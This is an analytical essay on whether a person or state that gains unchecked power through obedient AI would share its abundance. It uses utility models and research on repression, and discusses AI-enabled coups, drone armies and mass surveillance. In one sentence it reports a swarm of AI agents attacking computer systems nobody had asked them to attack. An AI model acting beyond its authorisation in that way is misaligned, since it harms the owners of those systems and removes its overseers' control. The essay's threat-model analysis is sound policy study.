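# Would a victor made rich by AI be generous? Abundance, repression and unchecked power

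## The argument that a victor could afford to be kind

Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think that one state, company or small group could use it to gain lasting control of the world. Many of them think this would be a catastrophe for everyone on the losing side. A smaller number reply that AI would also make the winner so rich, and so safe from rivals, that he would have little reason to mistreat anyone. He could give the rest of humanity wealth and freedom and hardly notice the loss, but the two sides disagree about whether he would.

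### The scenario

An *unchecked victor* is a person, faction or state that controls decisive AI power and that no one, inside or outside, can remove or resist. In this scenario, the victor's AI is *aligned* in the narrow sense that it reliably does whatever its controller wants. Many people use the word for AI with good values, which the scenario doesn't guarantee. The economy reaches *post-scarcity abundance*, meaning it produces so much that a good material life for everyone takes a negligible share of total resources. Some things, such as high rank or distant star systems, can still be scarce.

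The AI would have to be far more capable than a good assistant. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a model that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks at a time, and operates robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or all on the same one. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

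To win, the owner would need this talent in particular fields. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how a small group might seize power, concerns systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. To stay unchecked afterwards, he would also need machines to do the work of soldiers, police and officials, because people in those jobs could stop obeying him.

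The argument also relies on abundance. Amodei suggests that sustained growth of 10–20% a year may be possible, which would multiply output by about 11 to 95 over 25 years. In more radical versions of the scenario, thousands of years of technical progress happen in a few years, and the victor could give away whole star systems.

The argument for a kind victor applies only if his AI systems obey him, which is a large assumption. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. If developers cannot fix that kind of failure, the victor may not control the AI that gave him power, and his generosity hardly matters.

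### Too much surplus to fight over

The fullest short statement of the argument is in the essayist Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Alexander mainly disputes that countries are in an AI race at all. He argues that nobody won the race for electricity, cars or computers in a way that mattered for long. A few inventors got rich, every developed country got the technology, and the balance of power stayed roughly the same. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. AI would resemble them only if a system improved itself past some threshold so quickly that whoever came second had nothing comparable. Alexander doubts this will happen, and doubts even more that an AI that rewrote itself that fast would still do what its makers wanted.

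Alexander then supposes that it does happen and that the AI obeys. He goes through familiar complaints about three powerful men (Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg) and argues that each depends on conditions that would be gone. On his account, Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared revolt. Nobody would worry about Biden overregulating small businesses if anyone could ask an AI to build them a private utopia. The ruler would find "too much surplus for dividing-the-surplus problems to feel compelling anymore". Alexander thinks that a ruler who is not "actively a sadist" can let people enjoy what the technology provides and add a few basic rules against hurting each other.

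Alexander is half joking in places, and he opens with a disclaimer that he does not work on AI policy. He also concedes that his argument depends heavily on the exception for sadists. He thinks all three men meet this standard, while some ideologues and "terrible people" would not, and in 2023 he thought those people were far from the cutting edge of AI. He thinks some political questions would remain, such as how many children people may have and who gets the star systems nearest Earth, which he expects to carry higher status. He is content to leave these to the Chinese legislature, the US constitution or the corporate charter of Meta, Zuckerberg's company.

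*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) makes a narrower claim. Tom Davidson leans towards the view that the world should fear a human with absolute power more than an AI with it, but he lists one consideration on the other side. Bad people often hurt others for instrumental reasons, to get something else such as money, office or safety. Someone who already leads the world and has amazing technology and material plenty has less to gain that way, so Davidson says he might behave better once his power is secure. But the same list includes sadism and revenge, which plenty does not remove. Davidson also suspects that the sort of person who seizes power would be worse than average to begin with.

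The argument can also be made with much less technological change. Bayesian Investor's *Beating China to ASI* (2025) assumes that AI matters about as much as the industrial revolution, or a bit more. Bayesian Investor still expects a leader with an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI, AI far beyond human ability) to feel secure enough not to need to suppress dissent, and thinks a little altruism would then be enough for things to turn out well. The danger in this version is that a psychopath is the first to control such a system.

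The same post also illustrates why a ruler's competence matters. It traces the worst disaster of Communist rule in China to subordinates who persuaded Mao that the country had achieved agricultural miracles. Good intentions would not have helped much, because Mao was wrong about the facts. A loyal superintelligence would have less reason to flatter the victor and could tell him how to help people, so he would only need to want to help them.

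### Four premises

Put together, these writers are relying on something like the following argument.

1. Wealth: a good life for everyone else costs the victor a negligible share of what he controls.
2. Security: no one can overthrow him, so repression no longer protects him. (*Repression* means using coercion, surveillance or censorship to stop people from speaking, organising, worshipping or living as they choose.)
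3. Goodwill: he wishes others at least slightly well, and he acts on that wish when acting on it is nearly free.
4. No remaining motive: he wants nothing that requires others to have less or to be unfree.

Conclusion: everyone else receives both plenty and freedom.

Wealth and goodwill together produce *cheap generosity*, which is giving others something they value greatly at almost no cost to the giver. Even a little goodwill can be enough. A ruler who cares about strangers a millionth as much as about himself might still feed and house all of them if doing so costs little compared with what he has left over.

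The fourth premise, that the victor has no remaining motive to repress people, is demanding. Security removes one such motive, the fear of losing power, but the premise is false if any other remains. One that could remain is a *zero-sum motive*, a reason to deny others something because their having it leaves less for oneself. The future Alexander describes may include one, since only so many people can have the prestigious star systems near Earth. A ruler might also want other people to live a certain way, and no number of star systems would satisfy that wish.

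Alexander requires only that the ruler not be a sadist, which is a weaker condition than having goodwill and no other motives. A zealot who takes no pleasure in suffering meets it, although Alexander clearly means to exclude some ideologues. An indifferent ruler meets it too. His neglect does no harm if people already own the robots that feed them, but if he controls every robot, they live on whatever he remembers to order for them. An unchecked victor controls the decisive AI power, which puts his subjects much closer to the second situation, so the argument requires some goodwill as well as the absence of malice.

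The premises can also fail separately. A victor with goodwill and one remaining motive to repress, such as an intolerance of criticism, might make everyone rich and still censor them. Only half of the conclusion would then hold, even though he had no economic reason to withhold wealth and no security reason to censor.

### The warning from Aschenbrenner and Amodei

The best-known warnings about an authoritarian victory begin from the same fact as the optimistic argument, that nobody could resist the winner.

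In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage", according to a chapter abstract reproduced on Bmann Consulting's page about the series. He writes that a dictator with superintelligence would hold "concentrated power unlike any we've ever seen" and could impose his will on other countries (quoted by 80eight). He concludes, "The torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what human minds can. Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* collects this line along with similar ones from politicians and investors. In an interview quoted in Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), Aschenbrenner said the survival of liberal democracy was at stake.

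Amodei argues that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits on how inhumane they will be. A government that hands those jobs to AI escapes these limits. He describes millions or billions of armed drones, enough to defeat any army and follow every citizen around, and surveillance that reads the world's electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. He also expects personalised AI agents, after years of getting to know someone, to be capable of shaping most of that person's opinions. His later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that professionally trained humans would be more likely to object to. He thinks the resulting repression could be permanent.

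China's ruling Communist Party comes first on his list of worries. Democratic governments come second, because AI tools need so few operators that officials could get around the safeguards that normally stop an army from turning on its own population. He also lists AI companies, which he admits is awkward to say.

I think this warning is strong on what a victor could do but much less complete on what he would do. Human helpers restrain a cruel ruler, but they can also restrain a kind one, who may have to buy off generals and party factions before he does anything for the public. Without them, the outcome depends almost entirely on what the ruler wants, so the good cases may get better while the bad cases get much worse. Alexander could accept everything Amodei writes about drones and surveillance and still ask why someone with nothing to fear would bother to use them.

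Amodei does offer some evidence about what a victor would want, since one of his criteria for whom to worry about is a history of repression. The strength of this evidence depends on why the regime repressed people. A regime that did so out of conviction or a taste for dominance would probably continue after winning, but one that did so out of fear might stop once it had nothing left to fear.

Amodei also points out that repression does not require a single winner. Several blocs could each have powerful AI, with none able to defeat the others, while their populations have none to defend themselves with. The rulers would be safe from their subjects but still afraid of each other. The optimistic argument does not cover them, because it assumes a ruler who faces no threat from inside or outside.

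Amodei's most recent position is more open to cooperation. In a September 2026 essay, he proposed that companies improve AI more slowly, in three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as verification allows. He still sees a rival's victory as intolerable. According to Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the same essay applies the words "grave danger" and "militarily existential" to China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks, among other things, how a marginal lead in AI models is supposed to turn into military domination.

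### How much risk is a rival's defeat worth?

Governments are already taking positions that assume an answer to whether a victor would be generous. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". A country that races gives its developers less time to make their systems safe. How much of that danger it should accept depends heavily on how bad the world would be if its rival won.

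A toy calculation makes the dependence visible. Score a world in which one's own side wins at 1, human extinction at 0, and a world in which the rival wins at *v*. Suppose that going slowly carries no risk of extinction but lets the rival win 30% of the time. Racing cuts the rival's chance to 10% of the cases in which humanity survives, and adds a probability *r* that AI kills everyone. Going slowly is then worth 0.7 + 0.3*v*, and racing is worth (1 − *r*)(0.9 + 0.1*v*). The two are equal when

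*r* = 0.2(1 − *v*) / (0.9 + 0.1*v*).

If Alexander is right and the rival's world is nearly as good as one's own (*v* = 0.95), racing is worth an extinction risk of about 1%. If the rival's world is no better than extinction (*v* = 0), the figure is 22%. If it is as bad as one's own is good (*v* = −1), the figure is 50%. The probabilities behind these figures are invented, but only *v* differs between the three cases. This is why Alexander can conclude that we should not trade humanity's chance of survival for a preferred choice among Chinese, American and corporate rule, while someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes could accept a dangerous race.

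The relevant *v* is an average over the rulers who might win, so a decent typical ruler isn't enough. Suppose nine rivals in ten would produce a world worth 0.95 and the tenth a hell worth −4. The average falls to about 0.46, and the risk worth running rises from 1% to between 11% and 12%.

A rival who gets ahead might not try to rule anyone else, which weakens the case for racing. Panickssery separates the fear that China would overthrow Western governments from the lesser fears that its system would gain prestige abroad and that its regime would become impossible to topple at home. He considers the fear of conquest unfounded, citing China's single foreign military base and its lack of interest in exporting its institutions. He also states the obvious reply, that countries may look peaceful only until they are able to conquer others. I find that reply fairly persuasive for a country with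 a monopoly on superintelligence.

The other complication is the score of 1 for one's own side. Bayesian Investor doubts that many of the people likely to control a superintelligence, American or Chinese, would submit to voters if they could crush any rebellion, and thinks leaders vary far more within each country than between the two. If so, victory for one's own side would also bring an unchecked ruler whose character is uncertain, and racing would mostly change who that ruler is.

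## How cheap generosity becomes as wealth grows

The argument's first premise is that a good life for everyone else would take a negligible share of what an unchecked ruler controls. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an everyday version of this idea in the Big Think interview *Philosopher Nick Bostrom’s predictions on life in an AI utopia*. He said people find it easier to be generous after a big windfall, whereas when there isn't enough for everybody the only question is who will starve. As a ruler's wealth grows, a gift of fixed size becomes a smaller share of it. But how much he minds losing that share depends on what he wants, and some rulers would mind however rich they became.

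### The price of a good life for everyone

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, put a number on the premise in a passage headed "Cornucopia". They imagine an economy so large that 5% of world output would pay every person $40,000 a year and also give them futuristic healthcare, entertainment and other services. For 7.6 billion people, the payments come to about $304 trillion a year, so total output would have to be about $6,000 trillion. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries. The economy would therefore have to reach roughly 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. (The sum covers only the payments, so the healthcare and entertainment would have to be very cheap by then or come out of the $40,000.)

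That takes about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about 210 years. At the 10–20% annual growth that Amodei thinks possible, they would take between 21 and 45 years. Bostrom and his co-authors also cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that output could double every year or even every month once machines match human intelligence. Six doublings would then take six years or six months.

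A victor might win long before he is this rich. After 25 years of 10% growth, the economy would be only 11 times its 2017 size, and the same payments would take between a fifth and a third of everything produced, which he could afford but would certainly notice.

Bostrom and colleagues consider a single state so rich that spending 0.1% of its output on foreign aid could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. Whether a poor state gives 0.1% or nothing makes little difference to anyone, but for this state the same choice decides whether much of the world stays poor. Going from 1% to 10% would matter far less, because at 1% the recipients would already live well.

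Their other example is a planner who cares mostly about people who like meat and slightly about animals. In a poor economy, she permits factory farming because it keeps meat cheap. As the economy grows, she can eventually afford to legislate against it. The more she cares about animals, the sooner this happens, and if she doesn't care about them at all, it never happens. But in a rich enough economy, a planner who cares a great deal and one who cares "at least a tiny little bit" do much the same thing.

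So in a cornucopia, they argue, policy should worry less about raising the average amount of altruism and more about the chance that it ends up at zero. They call the goal *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the mathematical symbol for a very small positive quantity. An epsilon-magnanimous future fulfils a wide range of values once doing so takes only a minute fraction of total resources. It would fund basic incomes, community projects, works of art and help for wild animals. Part of their case is that nobody knows for certain which moral views are right, and a very rich decision-maker could satisfy many of them with very little of its wealth.

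This is a recommendation, not a prediction of how a victor would behave. Bostrom and his co-authors see two ways to secure it: many people with different values could each keep some influence over the future, or one extremely powerful actor could happen to be epsilon-magnanimous. The argument for a kind victor depends entirely on the luck of the right person winning. In the same paper, they warn that the members of a regime kept in power by automated security could take a larger share of national output.

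Epsilon-magnanimity also covers only values that rulers have little objection to besides their cost. A ruler who thinks free medicine is too expensive will become willing to fund it as he gets richer. But if he bans a newspaper because he hates what it prints, more wealth gives him no reason to lift the ban.

The calculation also assumes a fixed 7.6 billion recipients. Bostrom and his co-authors expect digital minds that could copy themselves very quickly, and they point out that no state could promise to support every new one as rich countries support children. If claimants multiply as fast as output, the share of output needed to support them won't fall. They suggest, among other things, that anyone who creates a new mind should first set aside enough money to give it a decent life. Even a generous victor might therefore need to control who may create new people, which is one of the questions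 Alexander expected to remain.

### What the gift costs the giver

A gift can be a tiny share of someone's wealth and still feel expensive to him. Economists model the satisfaction a person gets from wealth with a utility function. A common choice is the logarithm, *U* = ln *W*, where *U* is satisfaction and *W* is wealth. With this formula, every doubling of wealth adds 0.69 to *U*, whether wealth rises from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million.

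Suppose a victor with wealth *W* and logarithmic utility gives away a fixed amount *G*. His utility falls by ln *W* − ln(*W* − *G*), which is about *G*/*W* when the gift is a small share of his wealth. If he controls $6,000 trillion a year, giving away the $304 trillion for basic incomes lowers his utility by about 0.05. With a hundred times as much wealth, the same gift lowers it by about 0.0005, like a loss of $50 for someone with $100,000.

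But if he gives away a fixed share *s* of his wealth, he loses −ln(1 − *s*), which does not depend on his wealth *W*. He loses 0.11 by giving up a tenth and 0.69 by giving up half. Such a victor might happily feed the world but be no more willing to share ownership of it after his wealth has grown a thousandfold than before.

The table compares him with rulers who want other things. In the second row, *K* is the wealth at which the ruler is halfway to complete satisfaction. In the last row, *m* is his average subject's wealth, and the gift multiplies it by *k*.

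| What he cares about | Utility | Cost of giving a fixed amount *G* | Cost of giving a fixed share *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional changes in wealth | ln *W* | about *G*/*W*, falling towards zero | −ln(1 − *s*) at any wealth |
| Reaching a comfortable level | *W*/(*W* + *K*) | about *GK*/*W*², falling faster | falls towards zero |
| Every unit equally | *W* | *G* at any wealth | *sW*, which grows |
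| His lead over his subjects | ln(*W*/*m*) | at least ln *k* at any wealth | at least −ln(1 − *s*) at any wealth |

With logarithmic utility, a victor with even slight goodwill will eventually pay for everyone else to live well if he keeps getting richer. Suppose he values their living well as much as a 0.1% rise in his own wealth. He pays once the $304 trillion cost is less than about a thousandth of what he has, which takes an economy about 3,750 times the size of 2017's, or 12 doublings. With a thousandth of that goodwill, he would need a thousand times the wealth, or ten more doublings. The same reasoning applies as in the example of the planner and the factory farms, and a ruler with no goodwill never pays.

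The second row describes a *satiable preference*, a want that a finite amount of resources nearly fulfils, so that having more adds little. This is the best case for everyone else, because a rich enough victor could give away almost everything and barely notice. Let *K* be $1 billion and suppose the victor has $1 trillion. Giving away 90% of it lowers his satisfaction by about 0.009, on a scale where 1 is complete satisfaction. If he has $1,000 trillion, giving away 90% lowers it by 0.000009.

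A ruler with a *linear preference*, who values each further unit of resources as much as the last, is much harder to please. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives some examples. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, want to own galaxies as collector's items, or want ever more shrines to himself. If a shrine costs $1 billion, paying for the world's basic incomes means giving up 304,000 shrines a year. Whether he can afford 6 million shrines or 600 million, he will pay only if he would rather see everyone live well than have 304,000 more shrines. Epsilon is no longer enough, because growing richer doesn't reduce how much goodwill he needs.

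A ruler who cares only about how far ahead he is may refuse to give even a tiny share of his wealth. Suppose he controls $1 million trillion a year and his average subject lives on $1,000. Raising everyone to $40,000 takes about 0.03% of his resources, but it cuts his lead, measured as a ratio, by a factor of 40. In the table's terms he loses ln 40, or about 3.7, and he would mind that as much as losing 97.5% of his wealth. If he only wants to come first, by any margin, he loses nothing he cares about by making the same gift.

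### Which want wins as he gets richer

Most people have several of these wants, and wealth changes which one they spend the most on. In an optimistic argument that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, selfish wants are usually satisfied quickly, while the wish to do good is satisfied slowly or never, so a very rich person with even a weak wish to do good should eventually spend almost everything on it. They accept the logic but doubt that the outcome would be good, because most of the resources go to whichever want is satisfied most slowly, and that could just as well be the want for the galaxies or the shrines.

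Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), which Davidson co-wrote, works through an example. A ruler with $100 trillion can buy three things at $1 a unit: basics for himself, such as food and luxuries; simulated copies of himself; and new civilisations of flourishing people, which everyone in the example values a little. His utility is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x*, *y* and *g* are the amounts he spends on basics, copies and civilisations. The square root means that basics lose their appeal as he buys more of them. After $400, another dollar of basics adds less than another dollar of copies, so all the remaining money goes on copies. He spends nothing on the civilisations because he values a dollar of copies 5 billion times as much. If he had ten times the money, he would still spend $400 on basics and nothing on anyone else.

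If ten billion people with these tastes share the $100 trillion equally and agree to tax themselves, $99 trillion goes to the civilisations. Because everyone pays the same tax, each dollar a voter gives up brings $10 billion of spending on something he values slightly, which is worthwhile even for someone this selfish. A lone ruler would have to fund all of that spending himself.

The numbers are only illustrative. Forethought considers it quite plausible that people will value their private projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and a ratio of a few billion somewhat plausible. The example also assumes that nobody values anyone else's food or shelter, so it doesn't show that a ruler with ordinary pity would let people starve. He would spend the first few thousand dollars on a hungry person if that mattered more to him than spending the same amount on more copies.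 The example does show that someone can have real goodwill and still never spend money on it, if he also has a want that is never satisfied.

Other plausible preferences give a more hopeful result. Davidson and his co-authors note that people today often seem to give a roughly fixed fraction of what they have, however much doing good costs. If a ruler keeps giving 0.1% of his wealth out of habit, he will give $600 trillion once he controls $600,000 trillion. That is about twice what the basic incomes cost.

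A victor's wants may also differ from the average person's. Bostrom and his co-authors think most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Somebody who gambles for control of the whole world may well feel differently. The same note from Forethought suggests that people whose wants can be satisfied may end up with fewer resources, partly because they have less reason to take risky bets with large prizes. Both points suggest that a victor is more likely than the average person to have linear wants. They are weaker evidence about a leader who seeks control only because he fears what a rival would do with it, since his own wants could be quite modest.

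### Drexler's thousandfold economy

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that abundance gives rivals a reason to cooperate. His talk to effective altruists, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), considered a world in which several powerful groups can see that AI is about to make them all vastly richer. "Paretotopian" combines "utopia" with the name of Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it leaves someone better off and nobody worse off.

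Drexler makes his case with diagrams, but a numerical example works just as well. Suppose two parties, A and B, each hold 0.5 of a fixed total of 1 unit of resources, so whatever one gains the other loses. If the total grows to 1.5, both could gain, but if A takes 90%, B falls to 0.15, so they still have strong reason to fight. If the total grows to 1,000 and A takes 90%, B has 100, which is 200 times what it started with.

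Drexler then switches to logarithmic utility. If A and B split the 1,000 equally, each gains ln(500/0.5), or about 6.9. Taking 90% raises A's gain only to ln(900/0.5), or about 7.5. Most of the benefit comes from being part of the boom, and a bigger share adds little.

The last step is that "greed brings risk". A party that tries to take nearly everything will meet resistance and may fail. Suppose a failed grab leaves A with the 0.5 he started with. After 50% growth, trying to grab 90% is a better bet than splitting equally unless the chance of failure is above 59%. After thousandfold growth, an 8% chance of failure is enough to make it the worse bet. If failure means a war that destroys what A already has, he should be even more cautious.

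A weakness of the argument is that the difference between having 50% and having 90% never shrinks. It is ln 0.9 − ln 0.5, about 0.59, whether the total is 1 or 1,000. It only becomes small relative to A's best possible gain, falling from 59% of that gain after 50% growth to 8% after thousandfold growth.

Drexler acknowledges the problem in a footnote to his written version, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He compares the difference between having $100,000 and $200,000 a year to spend with the difference between $100 million and $200 million. Logarithmic utility treats the two differences as equal, but most people starting from $100,000 would care far more about the first. Drexler concludes that the value of a difference depends on how much a person has when he judges it. His argument therefore needs people to face a single decision about the whole expansion before it happens, which he says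 is not the same as a series of smaller decisions along the way.

This is a reasonable reply for rivals who are still negotiating, but an unchecked victor decides after the boom. He already has the 1,000 and measures losses against his new wealth, so going from 900 to 500 means giving up almost half of what he owns. Drexler's footnote gives no reason to expect that he will still judge this against the 0.5 he once had.

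The footnote fits satiable preferences better. People may care little about the second $100 million because there isn't much left that they want to buy. With the formula *W*/(*W* + *K*) and *K* set to 1, the difference between holding 50% and holding 90% falls from 0.14 when the total is 1 to less than 0.001 when the total is 1,000. Drexler lists satiable wants as a further reason for rivals to cooperate, but they would have to be a victor's main reason to be generous.

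The risk of conflict has disappeared too, because by definition nobody can resist the victor. Without that risk, a ruler with logarithmic utility and no goodwill always does better by keeping more. Drexler's argument is therefore much stronger as a case for striking a deal before anyone wins, while each side still has something to fear from the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that timing matters, because some people may want ordinary comforts first and have linear wants only after that. A bargain struck today could give these people most of what they want by securing the comforts. Once they are very rich, only their linear wants are unmet, and those are much harder to satisfy.

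The case for a modest gift holds despite these objections. If the economy grows a thousandfold and the victor keeps 99% of it and gives B the remaining 1%, B has 10, which is 20 times what he started with. This gift lowers the victor's utility by 0.01. Giving B half would lower it by 0.69, about 70 times as much.

The gift can also leave the social order intact. In Drexler's picture, the billionaires stay at the top and build starships, while the global poor "only have orbital spacecraft". In his written version, he concedes that the desire for power over other people remains a problem, since making everyone richer doesn't satisfy it.

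### What stays scarce

All these formulas treat wealth as one substance that the victor can spend on anything. In practice some things become much cheaper than others.

Information becomes the easiest thing to give away. Drexler's written version mentions non-rivalrous goods, which one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. A victor could publish the design of a medicine and lose nothing, even if he had linear wants. Making the medicine still takes matter and energy, as does running the AI doctor that prescribes it.

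Land on Earth hardly becomes more plentiful as wealth grows. Divided equally among everyone alive, it comes to a little under two hectares each, including deserts and Antarctica, and a thousandfold rise in output wouldn't change that figure. People can live in taller buildings, or perhaps in space. But if the victor wants a particular coastline or holy city for himself, economic growth won't create another, and the people who live there may not accept a better house elsewhere.

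The Sun would also be hard to replace. *On Eating the Sun* considers it as a source of mass and energy for computers. The Sun is 8 light-minutes away and contains the vast majority of the mass within 4 light-years of Earth, while the next star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light-years away. A ruler who wanted as much computing power as possible, soon, would therefore start with the one star that people live beside. Earth catches less than a two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a ruler with logarithmic utility would lose almost no utility by leaving us our daylight. A ruler with linear utility would still value that light, because it carries thousands of times the power that humanity uses today.

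Bostrom and his co-authors cite an estimate that 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars are reachable, assuming that no other civilisation has claimed them. Giving one to each person now alive would take less than a hundred-millionth of the total. Most of these stars would take an extremely long time to reach, but Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people who expect to live for a very long time may not mind the wait. The supply is far smaller for people who are impatient or who care about the prestige of living near Earth.

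Sharing can also require little sacrifice when people want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society in which most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible wherever there is room. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they want. Similarly, a victor who wants as many galaxies as possible could leave the Milky Way to his subjects, since it contains well under a millionth of the reachable stars. This works less well if he particularly cares about our galaxy, or if his subjects also want as much as they can get. Forethought expects much smaller gains from compromise when both sides have linear wants, because each side usually does about as well by keeping its resources for itself.

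A majority and a minority can compromise by trading because each controls something the other wants. An unchecked victor could take anything his subjects might offer, so they get the Milky Way only if he chooses to give it to them.

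## Fear of overthrow as a reason to repress

Rulers lock up critics and read other people's messages partly because they fear losing power. The argument's second premise is that a victor would be secure. That security would free his subjects only if fear is a large part of why rulers repress and victory removes it.

### How governments respond to threats

There is strong evidence that threats lead to repression. *State Repression and Political Order* (Davenport, 2007) reviewed about 40 years of quantitative research. Every statistical study of the question had found that governments repress more when people challenge them, regardless of the countries, periods and measures used. Davenport calls this the "Law of Coercive Responsiveness".

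Early researchers treated repression as a pathology that came with poverty or a closed political system. Later ones mostly assume that leaders choose it after weighing its benefits, its drawbacks, its odds of success and other ways to keep control. This fits Alexander's argument, because a leader who gains nothing from repression has no reason to use it.

We can't tell from the law how a ruler who faces no threat would behave, because no researcher has ever had one to study. Governments also repress people who have done very little. Davenport's example is the American Communist Party, which behaved fairly tamely from the 1930s to the 1960s but still faced a severe campaign against it. His explanation is that governments react to what challengers want as well as what they do, and the communists wanted to replace the whole system.

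He returned to that campaign in *Licensing Repression* (2015). Governments sometimes name a threat before any dissent takes place, which lets them use coercion without the usual consequences, such as losing office. This is *preventive repression*, coercion that aims to stop opposition before it forms, so a very repressed country can also be very calm. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) contrasts preventive repression with mass killing and torture, which governments tend to use against activists who have already mobilised.

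A ruler may also judge how dangerous a group is by comparing it with others. *Repression, Group Threat, and the Threat Environment*, a conference paper, points out that the same sort of group can be a major threat in one country and a minor annoyance in another, depending on which other groups exist there. A victor who has beaten his serious enemies might start to worry about people he used to ignore.

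### When repression pays

The cost-benefit view fits into a simple rule. Suppose repression lowers a ruler's chance of losing power by *d*, he values keeping power at *V*, and repression costs him *c*. He represses if

*d* × *V* > *c*.

The table applies the rule to three rulers, with invented numbers.

| Ruler | Fall in the chance of losing power (*d*) | Value of power (*V*) | Benefit (*dV*) | Cost (*c*) | Does he repress? |
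|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dictator | 1 percentage point | 100 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Ruler with powerful AI who could still lose | 0.05 percentage points | 10,000 | 5 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Ruler at zero risk | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.1 | No |

Repression protects the ruler in the middle row only a twentieth as much as it would protect the ordinary dictator, but its benefit to him is still 50 times its cost. He would stop repressing only if *d* fell below 1 in 100,000, compared with a threshold of 1 in 50 for the ordinary dictator.

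AI could change all three numbers at once. It could make the ruler safer, which lowers *d* and makes repression less worthwhile. But it could also make power more valuable and replace expensive police with cheap machines, and both changes make repression more worthwhile. Unless the risk falls to zero, we can't tell from the rule whether he will repress more or less.

How much *V* grows depends on what the ruler wants. A ruler with satiable preferences may find ruling a galaxy hardly better than ruling a country, while for one with linear preferences *V* grows along with the economy. But *V* also includes what happens to rulers who fall, often prison or death. Even a ruler with modest wants would give up a lot to avoid that, and he might give up more if medicine could extend his life by a thousand years.

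An unchecked victor faces no risk of overthrow by definition, but a real one would have to estimate the risk. He acts on his estimate of *d*, and when *V* is 10,000 and *c* is 0.1, he has to be extremely confident that he is safe before he stops repressing.

Abundance also makes it cheap for rulers to buy support. Davenport complains that researchers usually study repression and material benefits separately, although governments use both. In the mid-1930s, for example, US authorities purged the labour movement of its most radical members while improving conditions for workers and considering the Wagner Act, which protected trade unions. A victor could likewise give everyone a comfortable income and imprison the few people this did not win over.

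### What a ruler can't see

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a further reason for fear in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). People who are afraid of a ruler don't tell him what they think of him. The more he frightens them, the less he can learn from their praise, and he may respond to this uncertainty with still more repression. Wintrobe calls the problem the *dictator's dilemma*. (The rule above fits the dictators he calls tinpots, who want to stay in office and enjoy it, better than his totalitarians, who want as much power over people as they can get.)

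AI could solve the dilemma by letting the ruler find out what everyone thinks. The surveillance system Amodei describes would identify even the dissenters who have kept quiet. The ruler could then leave his supporters alone, but he could also punish people for opinions they had never expressed. Alternatively, AI could make people's opinions irrelevant. If machines do all the fighting and farming, the ruler doesn't need anyone's support, so he doesn't need to know whether he has it. The argument for a kind victor depends on this second possibility.

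Milan Svolik found in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that in the decades after the Second World War, regime insiders removed about two-thirds of the authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means, while popular uprisings removed about a tenth. Svolik also points out that a dictator who relies on soldiers to control the public gives those soldiers power over him. An automated army would take away that power, as long as nobody else could get control of the army.

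### Cheaper surveillance

New technology helps dissidents as well as the police, since both can use it to communicate and organise. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, put both effects into a game-theoretic model. A government chooses how much to repress, *r*, and an opposition group chooses how much effort to make, *p*. Read *G*(*p*) as the strength of the opposition's challenge and *S*(*r*) as the chance that repression blocks it. The government increases *r* until

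*S*′(*r*) × *G*(*p*) = the cost of a little more repression,

and the opposition increases *p* until

*G*′(*p*) × [1 − *S*(*r*)] = the cost of a little more effort.

So the government represses more when the opposition tries harder, and this repression leads the opposition to try less. If technology makes extra effort easier for both, repression rises, while the opposition's effort may go up or down. According to the abstract of *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, technology may strengthen authoritarian control by making a wide range of human rights abuses easier.

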